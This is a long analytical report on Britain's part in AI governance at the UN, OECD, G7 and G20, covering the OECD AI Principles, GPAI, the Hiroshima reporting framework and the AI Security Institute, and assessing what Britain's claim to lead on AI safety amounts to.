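# Britain's role in AI discussions at the UN, OECD and G7, and its claim to lead on AI safety

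## Which international forums deal with AI, and what does Britain claim about its place in them?

The United Kingdom discusses artificial intelligence (AI) with other states in several standing bodies, chiefly the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe. In November 2023 it also acted on its own initiative. It hosted the first of a series of international AI summits, at Bletchley Park, and set up a government institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test advanced AI models. Both Conservative and Labour governments have said that Britain leads the world on AI safety or is well placed to. How far the claim is justified depends partly on what membership of each body allows a country to do, and partly on what ministers mean by leading.

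### The forums and their powers

Each of the United Nations' 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects such as AI are not binding. The Security Council has fifteen members, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Britain is one of its five permanent members, with China, France, Russia and the United States, and any of the five can veto a decision. The permanent seat gives Britain a say over war and sanctions that few countries have, and a platform for raising new subjects. But most of the UN's general work on AI happens in the Assembly and in agencies such as UNESCO, its body for education, science and culture, where Britain's vote counts the same as any other country's.

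The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of about forty mostly rich democracies that collects data and drafts policy standards. China is not a member. Members work by consensus, so one government can hold up a text. They can adopt binding Decisions or non-binding Recommendations, and the OECD AI Principles of 2019 are a Recommendation. Britain is a founding member and sits on the committees that draft the standards.

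The G7 is a group of large industrial democracies made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda. Britain last held it in 2021. The leaders publish what they can all accept, and none of it is legally binding. Britain is one of only seven members, alongside the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

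The G20 works in the same informal way but has a much more mixed membership. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to the Danish news report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). They include China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so a G20 text on AI needs the consent of governments that agree on little else. Britain holds the presidency in 2027. It will choose the priorities, chair the negotiations and host the leaders in Manchester in November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). As chair, Britain can propose a draft but cannot override other members' objections.

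Of these five bodies, only the Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its conventions bind the states that ratify them. Britain signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 but had not ratified it by June 2026. It is also unclear how much ratification would require of Britain. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister in the House of Lords, described the convention as a way "to establish a clear international baseline". The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted those words to the House in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). In June she stressed that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and that each state has broad discretion in how to implement it.

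### Soft law, frontier AI, safety and security

Nearly everything else these bodies produce on AI is soft law, meaning international principles, codes and declarations that states or companies accept but no court enforces. Soft law can still change conduct. A government may copy a principle into statute, and a company that publicly promises to report on its safeguards gives critics something to check. But the penalty for ignoring soft law is embarrassment, which does not deter some governments and companies.

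Britain's claim mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical definition, because a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. These models are hard to govern because no single regulator covers everything one model can do, such as writing software, answering medical questions and helping an intruder break into a hospital's network. Few companies can build them, and most of those are American.

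AI safety covers all harms from AI, intended or not, including dangerous advice that a model gives by mistake and models that their operators can no longer control. AI security, as the British government uses the phrase, centres on misuse and threats to national security, such as a cyber-attack carried out with a model's help. The two overlap a good deal, but a government that speaks only of security is promising less, and the choice of word is a fair guide to what ministers had in mind at the time. The government's testing body began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

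### How the claim changed between 2021 and 2026

Britain claimed to lead on AI before it emphasised safety. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) called Britain "a global superpower in AI" and aimed to build the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance". The evidence it gave was mainly scientific and commercial, including Alan Turing, the London laboratory DeepMind, and Britain's third place in the world for private investment in AI companies in 2020, behind the United States and China. It also cited Britain's work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, its part in founding the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for applied AI work, and its lead on four AI projects at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Safety was a minor part of the strategy, though the government promised to watch for emerging safety issues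 and to study how the public sector could "mitigate catastrophic risks".

Britain's ambition had become more plainly diplomatic by March 2023, when the government promised in *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023) to "play a leading role" on AI at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN. Ministers now wrote of "AI safety and existential risks" (threats to the survival of humanity) and proposed an international dialogue on what they called general AI systems. They also described Britain as already "a leader in global conversations", citing its founding role in GPAI and its commitment to the OECD AI Principles. Helping to found GPAI is at least some evidence of initiative, but every other OECD member had also accepted the principles, so committing to them shows only membership. That May a minister again treated membership as evidence of leadership, telling MPs that "as a world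 leader in AI" Britain played an important role in governing it, and then listing the organisations it belonged to (Parallel Parliament, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, 2023).

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the strongest version of the claim at London Tech Week in June 2023, when he said that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". By October he was already saying that his government would not rush to regulate. Only the international summit, held at Bletchley in November, and the testing institute survived from his June ambition.

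Labour won the election of July 2024, and in January 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the government. Most of its fifty recommendations dealt with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in the economy. As in 2021, leadership mainly meant growth. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, gave a speech in April 2026 that the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* summarises. She called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies, for the sake of national security as well as prosperity. In July 2026, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, similarly described Britain as a "middle power" that needs national strengths and alliances to give it leverage.

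On 23 June 2026, the day after Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, peers questioned Lloyd about the global governance of AI. The exchange, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarises the government's position. Lloyd said Britain works through the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes. When Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked what leadership role she saw for the country, she replied that it was "well placed to lead, including through our AI Security Institute". Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe convention, and whether it was time to champion binding obligations instead of voluntary commitments. Lloyd gave no date and defended regulation sector by sector. When Lord Markham raised recent American restrictions on foreigners' access to certain advanced models, she cited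 Britain's plans for AI hardware and its fund for domestic AI companies. She spoke of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI but did not use the phrase "AI safety" in any of her answers.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, revived Britain's claim to lead on AI. Before addressing the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he recalled that Britain had "brought together the world's leading economies" in the global financial crisis and promised to "show that same leadership" on AI, according to remarks released by the Prime Minister's Office. In the speech, he said that decisions about the technology were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged to elected governments, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. He offered Britain as an honest broker of global principles and standards. *Burnham*, a Norwegian report from Teknisk Ukeblad, gives his reasons: Britain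 is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the European Union, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the Security Council and in the Commonwealth.

Two months later Burnham added a principle for Britain to promote as a broker. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs about a letter from AISI, which warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes his principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to adopt it in a "Manchester Compact", and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Loss of control is a safety problem in the term's original sense, and Burnham's version of Britain's claim is closer to Sunak's than to anything Labour ministers had said in the previous eighteen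 months.

### Four things that leading can mean

Britain's claim to lead has lasted five years, through several changes of content, partly because "lead" can mean different things. Ministers have used it to mean bringing states together, having the best expertise of any government, setting an example in law, and getting others to agree to something and keep to it. A country can do well at one of these and badly at another, so each needs its own evidence.

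Britain's ability to bring states together can be judged by who attended its meetings and whether they would have met anyway. A meeting that includes both American and Chinese officials is stronger evidence than one among allies, and a series that continues under other hosts is stronger evidence than a single event. Ordinary membership of the OECD or the G7 is very weak evidence, because every other member has it too. Other countries can also convene states. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI the day before Burnham spoke at the UN, and more than twenty countries joined, including Germany and Canada. When a peer asked in January 2026 whether Britain was making full use of its "convening power", Lloyd cited trade deals, bilateral talks and Britain's role as co-ordinator of an international network on the science of AI evaluation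 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The co-ordinator role is substantive, but it is technical and closer to expertise than to statecraft.

When ministers say Britain leads on AI safety, they now most often mean expertise. In the Lords in June and July 2026 they called AISI "world-leading", but proving that would require comparing it with other governments' testing bodies on how early they see new models, how much they can examine, what they publish, whether companies change models because of their findings, and whether other states adopt their methods. One minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is solid evidence of early access, but it does not show what the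 institute could have done if it had found something alarming.

Britain can set an example in AI law only if it passes a law and other countries copy it. The scholarly assessment *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* uses a similar test, which is whether the British approach strengthens the country's international influence, for instance through new initiatives that others emulate. It also lists benefits that governments hope for, including attracting AI companies and wider alignment with British values. A British statute on frontier AI that other parliaments borrowed from would be strong evidence that Britain had set an example. Ratifying the Council of Europe convention would be weaker evidence, since others wrote much of it and Lloyd reads it as requiring little that is new. Asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the government's minister mentioned AISI and a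 forthcoming bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Getting others to agree and comply is the hardest form of leadership to show, and it matters most for safety because hosting talks does not in itself make a dangerous model less harmful. A long list of signatures is poor evidence if the signatories don't have to do anything. Better evidence would be a commitment specific enough to break, a way to check compliance, and a government or company that changed course because of it. Showing Britain's own contribution would also require evidence of the drafts it wrote and the objections it overcame. In June, Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe told Lloyd that any agreement depends on the Chinese being willing to enter it, and on the Americans, who he said prefer to be in charge. She replied by describing Britain's plans for its own computing capacity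 and AI companies. In September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. A few hours later, Burnham offered the Assembly his services as a broker.

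## What has Britain contributed to the OECD's work on AI?

Britain has taken part in the OECD's work on AI since at least 2018, usually as one delegation among many. Its clearest contributions came from a few individual experts and from a set of government case studies on how to check AI systems. The OECD does not credit any British official with a particular part of its AI Principles, its main text on the subject. Britain's use of the principles is much easier to document than its influence on them.

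### How the OECD wrote its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The group had more than fifty members, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft and approved it in March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so China, which is not an OECD member, accepted much of the same text.

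The OECD's list of experts includes one British official, Edward Teather, a senior policy adviser at the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics team at DeepMind, joined as an invited expert, and John Shawe-Taylor of University College London helped the subgroups. None of them held a post in the group, which was chaired by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. The subgroups on the definition of AI and on the AI system life cycle had moderators from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. Committee drafting leaves little record of who suggested what, so Teather may have done more than the list shows. But a country that led the work would probably have held one of those posts.

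The Recommendation has ten principles. Under five of them, people and organisations actively involved in building or running AI systems should work for inclusive growth, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about their systems, keep them secure and safe, and be accountable for how those systems perform. Under the other five, governments should pay for research, support shared data and computing infrastructure, create rules that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate with other countries. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it.

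The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. A fuller revision in May 2024 added material on misuse, false information and the environment. Under another new provision, which bears directly on frontier AI, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, but only "as appropriate". Burnham's proposal of November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI has no such qualification, but the OECD had agreed on much of the idea two and a half years earlier. The OECD's published history of the revision does not name Britain, or any other government, as the source of the wording.

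### What Britain took from the OECD in 2023

In its AI white paper of March 2023, the UK government gave existing regulators five principles to apply, which it said "build on, and reflect our commitment to" the OECD's AI principles. The table shows both lists side by side, using the OECD's current headings, some of which it lengthened in 2024.

| OECD principle | British principle | What Britain changed |
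|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None | Left it out, including the aims of reducing inequality and protecting the environment |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fairness | Kept legal rights, non-discrimination and data protection; added unfair market outcomes; left out democratic values, social justice and labour rights |
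| Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Kept it, in proportion to the risk a system presents |
| Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness | Kept it almost unchanged |
| Accountability | Accountability and governance | Kept it, with more on oversight of the supply chain |
| No separate principle; the one on transparency covers information that people need to challenge a decision | Contestability and redress | Made it a principle of its own |

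The British list looks more ambitious only on contestability. The OECD asks for information that would help people challenge an AI system's output, while the white paper says that people should be able to contest a harmful decision. But it adds that the government's approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage", so anyone harmed by an AI system would have to rely on existing legal remedies.

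Britain also changed who has to act. The OECD addresses its first five principles directly to developers and operators, but the white paper addresses the British versions to regulators, who were to apply them in proportion to the risk and within their existing powers. So a developer's duties would depend on what its regulator asked for. The OECD had already recommended that organisations say when they are using AI, but the government was still asking the public whether requiring this would improve transparency.

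The British headings leave out human rights, but this matters less because the government told regulators in the white paper to take account of the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, which already apply. Leaving out labour rights and the environment reflects a narrower idea of what AI regulation is for. The white paper's principles also include no equivalent of the OECD's provision on overriding dangerous systems, which came later. The white paper is good evidence that Britain took the OECD's work seriously, as the OECD asks every adhering country to do.

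### The Global Partnership on AI

Britain has a better claim to initiative in helping to found GPAI, though the idea came from elsewhere. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then the leaders of France and Canada, began pushing for a global consensus on AI in 2019, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). GPAI started work in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including Britain, the United States, India and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Rachovitsa cites Britain's founding membership as part of how the country built international co-operation, but Britain shares that status with fourteen other members.

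GPAI divided its experts into four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation (GPAI, 2025). Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, co-chaired the data governance group with Maja Bogataj Jančič of Slovenia. In the summer of 2020, Tennison used *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on data governance* (Tennison, 2020) to invite bids to carry out the group's first two projects. The OECD's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* describes the group's later work on data trusts, institutions that look after data on behalf of the people it concerns.

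British organisations were also involved. In his speech *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, Philp, then data minister, praised Tennison's leadership and thanked the Open Data Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the Data Trusts Initiative. Tennison's post is the clearest example of a British expert leading part of an OECD-linked intergovernmental AI programme. Her group dealt with how people collect, share and use data, which has little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

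There is much less evidence of British funding. GPAI relies on expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which their host governments fund, and Britain has no such centre. The OECD mentions no British grant in its account of the partnership, and it asks new members for only €20,000 a year in dues.

By 2024 GPAI was in difficulty. Science|Business reported that it had weak support from the United States and hardly any involvement from China. The OECD was already running GPAI's secretariat alongside a separate one for its own AI work. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) set out the official proposal to combine the two programmes under the GPAI name, which would cut costs and duplication and put all the members on an equal footing. After months of talks among the members, Macron and Trudeau discussed GPAI's future privately at the G7 summit in June 2024, and ministers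 agreed to the merger in New Delhi in July. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the merged body. Britain took part in the talks as a member, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it drove the merger.

### British contributions since 2025

Britain's most relevant recent contribution is expertise it had funded, which the OECD used in a February 2026 paper on how far AI might advance by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) sets out four scenarios, from a halt in progress to systems that match or surpass people at most or all kinds of task, and describes all four as plausible on the evidence available in October 2025. It acknowledges comments from nine national delegations, including Britain's, and lists Jonas Sandbrink of the AI Security Institute among nine outside experts who made substantial contributions. Two of the others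 worked at the universities of Southampton and Loughborough. The paper also drew on discussions with the writers of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with a British secretariat, and the OECD says the paper fed into the report's 2026 edition.

Britain's part in a second paper, published on 13 February 2026, is less clear. The paper distinguishes AI agents, which act with some independence to reach a goal, from "agentic AI", in which several agents divide up a larger job. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, sixteen national delegations, including Britain's, gave comments, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject, but this shows little more than that Britain took part.

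The OECD's work on AI incidents is closer to the core of AI safety, and Britain is less visible there. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal 2025), published in March 2025, proposes a standard form for reporting cases in which an AI system causes harm, for example by injuring someone, disrupting critical infrastructure or violating people's rights. The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 found in four existing systems. If countries use the same form, a regulator in one can learn from a failure in another. The expert group's four chairs came from the European Commission, the American standards agency NIST, a Slovenian research institute and the US AI Safety Institute, the counterpart of Britain's own institute. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute and Rob Procter of the University of Warwick contributed comments, but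 the acknowledgements do not mention Britain's institute. The paper also names officials from more than ten governments, including those of India, Brazil and Germany, but none from Britain. British delegates may have commented in the committees that reviewed the drafts.

British academics contributed to the OECD's AI Capability Indicators of June 2025, which compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, such as language, problem solving and creativity. The OECD says the project took five years, and that 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and 25 more reviewed them. Its acknowledgements include Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds and Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh. The government support it acknowledges came from Germany's labour ministry.

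The British government's own clearest contribution is on AI assurance, the methods organisations use to check that an AI system works as it should and meets the rules. In June 2023 the government launched a collection of case studies showing how companies do this. After the Bletchley summit, the OECD agreed to feature them in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists the British collection among its partners, with Britain's AI Standards Hub, NIST and the European Commission. The material is practical and other countries can use it, but its status is uncertain. The OECD calls the case studies "vetted", while the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* says that including one is not a government endorsement. A foreign company or regulator changing its checks after reading them would be evidence of influence.

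The OECD has also given some attention to British regulation. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists an article of 3 September 2026 that discusses AI Live Testing, a scheme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator.

Other countries have built influence at the OECD by keeping the same people involved. Michael Schönstein represented Germany in the expert group of 2018–19, and in March 2025 he was one of three chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures, according to the OECD (2025). The other two worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM. Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia moderated a subgroup in 2018–19 and later co-chaired the group on AI incidents. Across those three groups and GPAI's group on data governance, Slovenia has held three leading posts and Britain one.

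### Does the OECD suit Britain?

Rachovitsa argues that the OECD is at the centre of so many AI partnerships because it can turn political principles into practices that governments can use in national regulation. It did this with its privacy guidelines, which, like its AI principles, were not binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, as AIhub points out. Its reporting form for AI incidents and its catalogue of assurance tools are attempts to do the same for AI, and it also collects companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima code. This approach suits Britain, which has no general AI law and relies on guidance from its regulators. Britain can offer methods and case studies without first passing a statute, and can do so in a forum that includes the United States.

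K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British development-research programme, objects that the OECD's members are all high-income countries and that it gives poorer ones no forum for negotiation. That is too strong, because Mexico and Colombia are members, and the merger with GPAI gave India, Brazil and Senegal a say in the AI work. But the merged body has done little to widen its reach since. By 2026 it had 46 member countries, only two more than at the merger, and the newcomers, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both rich. Senegal was still the only African member, although in 2024 an OECD official had called Africa a focus for recruitment. China is not a member, and any existing member could block it, because new members need unanimous consent.

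The OECD's limited membership matters more for some of Britain's aims than for others. A definition or a reporting form can be useful even if only some countries adopt it, and others can copy it later without joining the organisation. An agreement to keep frontier AI under human control would need more countries to take part, because a developer in a country that stayed out could carry on as before. Japan got round this problem in 2019 by using its G20 presidency to bring the OECD's AI principles to a group that includes China. Britain could do the same during its own presidency in 2027 with the OECD's wording on overriding and shutting down dangerous systems. But the G20 principles were voluntary, and a voluntary promise of human control would depend on each government's willingness to keep it.

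## What has Britain contributed to the G7's work on AI?

The G7's main achievement on AI is a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced systems. Japan started it, and Britain and the other members agreed to it. Britain's own initiatives have been smaller. As chair in 2021 it set up a group on technical standards, and in 2025 it agreed a partnership on AI testing with Canada.

### The British presidency of 2021

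Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, chaired the G7's digital ministers on 28 April 2021. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2021) covers six subjects, including telecoms supply chains, data flows and online safety. AI is not one of them and appears only in an annex on technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. In the annex, the ministers promised to help standards bodies take account of existing principles, including the OECD's on AI. They also opposed "government-imposed approaches" to remaking the standards system, probably with Chinese proposals for redesigning the internet in mind.

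The ministers recommended these subjects to their leaders, who met at Carbis Bay in Cornwall that June. According to the UK G7 Presidency (2021), by the end of November members had set up a contact group on digital standards, and their data protection authorities had discussed several topics, including AI. Britain also hosted a Future Tech Forum at the Science Museum in London, where governments, companies and academics discussed how to govern new technology.

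The contact group is the longest-lasting initiative relevant to AI that Britain started in the G7, and G7 digital ministers welcomed its continuing work in May 2026. But Britain gave AI very little room on the G7 agenda it set in 2021, the year its government called the country "a global superpower in AI".

### How the Hiroshima Process works

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process at the leaders' summit it hosted in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October the leaders published a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. The code recommends 11 actions to developers of advanced AI, such as finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. In December digital ministers placed both texts in a wider framework, with principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, according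 to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Nothing in the framework is legally binding.

At first, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was following the code. Ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 promised to monitor its use, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, including Britain, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version opened on 7 February 2025.

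The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD asked, for example, how a company tests a model before release, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft, and how users can tell they are dealing with a machine. Companies could answer at any length or mark a question as not applicable. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code.

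Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a company could write. Asked how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, Anthropic replied with one sentence directing readers to a section of its website. It answered most of the other questions the same way, including one about detecting insider threats. In a few answers it gave more detail, saying that it teaches all new staff its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and that it has signed an agreement with other members of an industry body to share information about threats. OpenAI answered the question about testing more fully, describing how people and automated tools try to make its models misbehave. Anthropic's website may well have held just as much detail, but a company can change its website at any time, so a link doesn't reliably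 show what the company was doing in April 2025.

### Who has reported, and what reviewers found

By late November 2026, the register in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* held 60 reports, including second reports from some organisations.

| Country | First round (2025) | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
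| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |

Britain and Italy are the only G7 countries with no reports, though Google, which owns the London laboratory DeepMind, reports as an American company. France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency, which suggests that a government can recruit companies if it tries. Britain has called for company transparency since 2023 and had at least one organisation in the pilot, so it could have recruited companies too.

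Reviewers have found the reports useful but short on detail. The OECD (2025) found that many organisations were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including deliberate attacks on their own systems. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that companies could use the exercise to clarify who was responsible for what and to spot gaps in their policies, but that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not separate their current practices from their plans. Thirteen reports described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so a customer would struggle to compare them.

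In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noticed that companies emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Britain has no comparable law.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026. Model developers, application developers and users of AI now answer different questions, and smaller firms get a simpler form. Companies can also refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue, which includes Britain's case studies on AI assurance, so they could find some British material there. More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Six months later, the register still did not include the French developer Mistral, which had pledged to report.

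### The code and the Bletchley summit

The G7 published its code two days before Britain opened the Bletchley summit. The code and the summit both dealt with the most capable models and relied on voluntary co-operation, but they served mostly different purposes. The G7 wrote guidance that seven like-minded governments and the European Union could agree on, and left companies to describe their own conduct. Britain invited China to Bletchley and used the summit to promote testing by governments. Such testing can show whether a company's account of its safeguards is accurate, which the OECD does not try to establish.

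The G7's work and the summit series overlapped once companies made separate safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, because a developer then had two sets of promises to keep. An OECD commentary has since called for the reporting framework to be aligned more closely with the summit series and the International AI Safety Report. This would be less necessary if Britain had designed the two efforts to fit together in 2023.

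Britain's influence on the wording of the code is hard to establish, because the G7 does not record who proposed which passage. Japan is known to have started the work, and the next three presidencies, Italy, Canada and France, continued it. Britain has a stronger claim to credit for the Bletchley summit, which it hosted that autumn.

### From Italy to Evian

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7's work on frontier AI focused mainly on monitoring the code. At Cernobbio in October, ministers reviewed the OECD's pilot and promised to finish the reporting framework by the end of the year, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from an American policy group. They missed that deadline by about five weeks. Italy also launched an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which works with African countries on computing and start-ups.

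By the time Canada hosted the leaders at Kananaskis in June 2025, the emphasis had moved to using AI. The leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" and announced a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help smaller firms adopt it. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that the discussions mostly left out rules for leading models. They thought the G7 could easily have agreed to research jointly how to evaluate models and to share intelligence about AI-enabled attacks, without any member losing its competitive advantage.

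Britain and Canada agreed a partnership between their AI institutes, and Britain signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026 and promised to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and co-ordinated evaluations. This is the most practical safety work to come out of Britain's dealings around a G7 summit, but Britain did not need the G7 for it, and the other five members are not involved.

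Frontier AI returned to the G7's agenda in 2026, largely because of events in the United States. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed governments with its ability to find flaws in software. Then, days before the leaders met at Evian in France, Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch. Executives from other countries' AI firms also attended, including Synthesia, a British company that makes AI-generated video, according to London Mercury's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*.

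The G7 leaders issued no joint declaration on AI at their summit, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). They gave frontier models one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), where they asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. Before the summit, an article in *G7 France* (2026) had proposed that members accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents and set up a shared system for reporting incidents. The leaders' statement included neither proposal, though either would have suited Britain, which already has a testing institute.

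The Evian summit therefore only partly answered the criticism of Kananaskis. The leaders now treated frontier AI as urgent, but focused mainly on access, financial stability and cyber-attacks. Their digital ministers had gone somewhat further in Paris on 29 May, when they acknowledged that criminals or hostile states might use AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither group mentioned the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, so the G7 had returned to what the British government calls AI security, but not to the whole of AI safety.

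Keir Starmer's main announcement at Evian was £1.3 billion of private investment in Britain, nearly all of it for energy. Only £25 million was for AI and digital services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The UK government has since announced a £100 million competition for British AI companies, and in the same announcement offered to open its AI Economics Institute to co-operation with G7 countries. That offer may help members study AI's effects on jobs and growth, but it is not a proposal for making frontier models safer.

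In a less prominent part of their text, the G7 (2026) ministers agreed to start talks on making different AI risk assessments easier to compare, and to include members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain co-ordinates. The ministers have so far promised only discussions, but if these produce a shared method for testing models, and companies have to use it to sell to G7 governments, Britain could have more influence on the result than it had on the code.

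### A small group without China

The case for working through the G7 is that a few governments with similar outlooks can agree quickly, and that the United States is one of them. Chan and Alden (2025), in *The G7 and the future of AI governance*, argue that its members still have enough in common to set an example, even though Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. They point to broad agreement that riskier uses of AI need closer oversight. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, adds that members keep their promises. His research group put average compliance with the digital commitments made at Kananaskis at 91%, and American compliance at 84%. But the main AI promises at Kananaskis were about adopting the technology, which governments wanted to do anyway. High compliance with those is weak evidence that they would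 hold their own companies to a costly safety limit.

Alden and Chan (2025), the same two London School of Economics scholars, were more worried a few months later, warning in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* that G7-centred rules could compete with Chinese-led ones, splitting technical standards and disrupting trade in AI. China has already proposed its own organisation for AI co-operation, aimed at poorer countries. The G7 has tried to widen support for the Hiroshima Process through a Friends Group, which had 57 countries by January 2026. But the OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in its member countries, in GPAI countries or in countries that adhere to its AI principles. China is in none of these groups, so Chinese developers cannot report.

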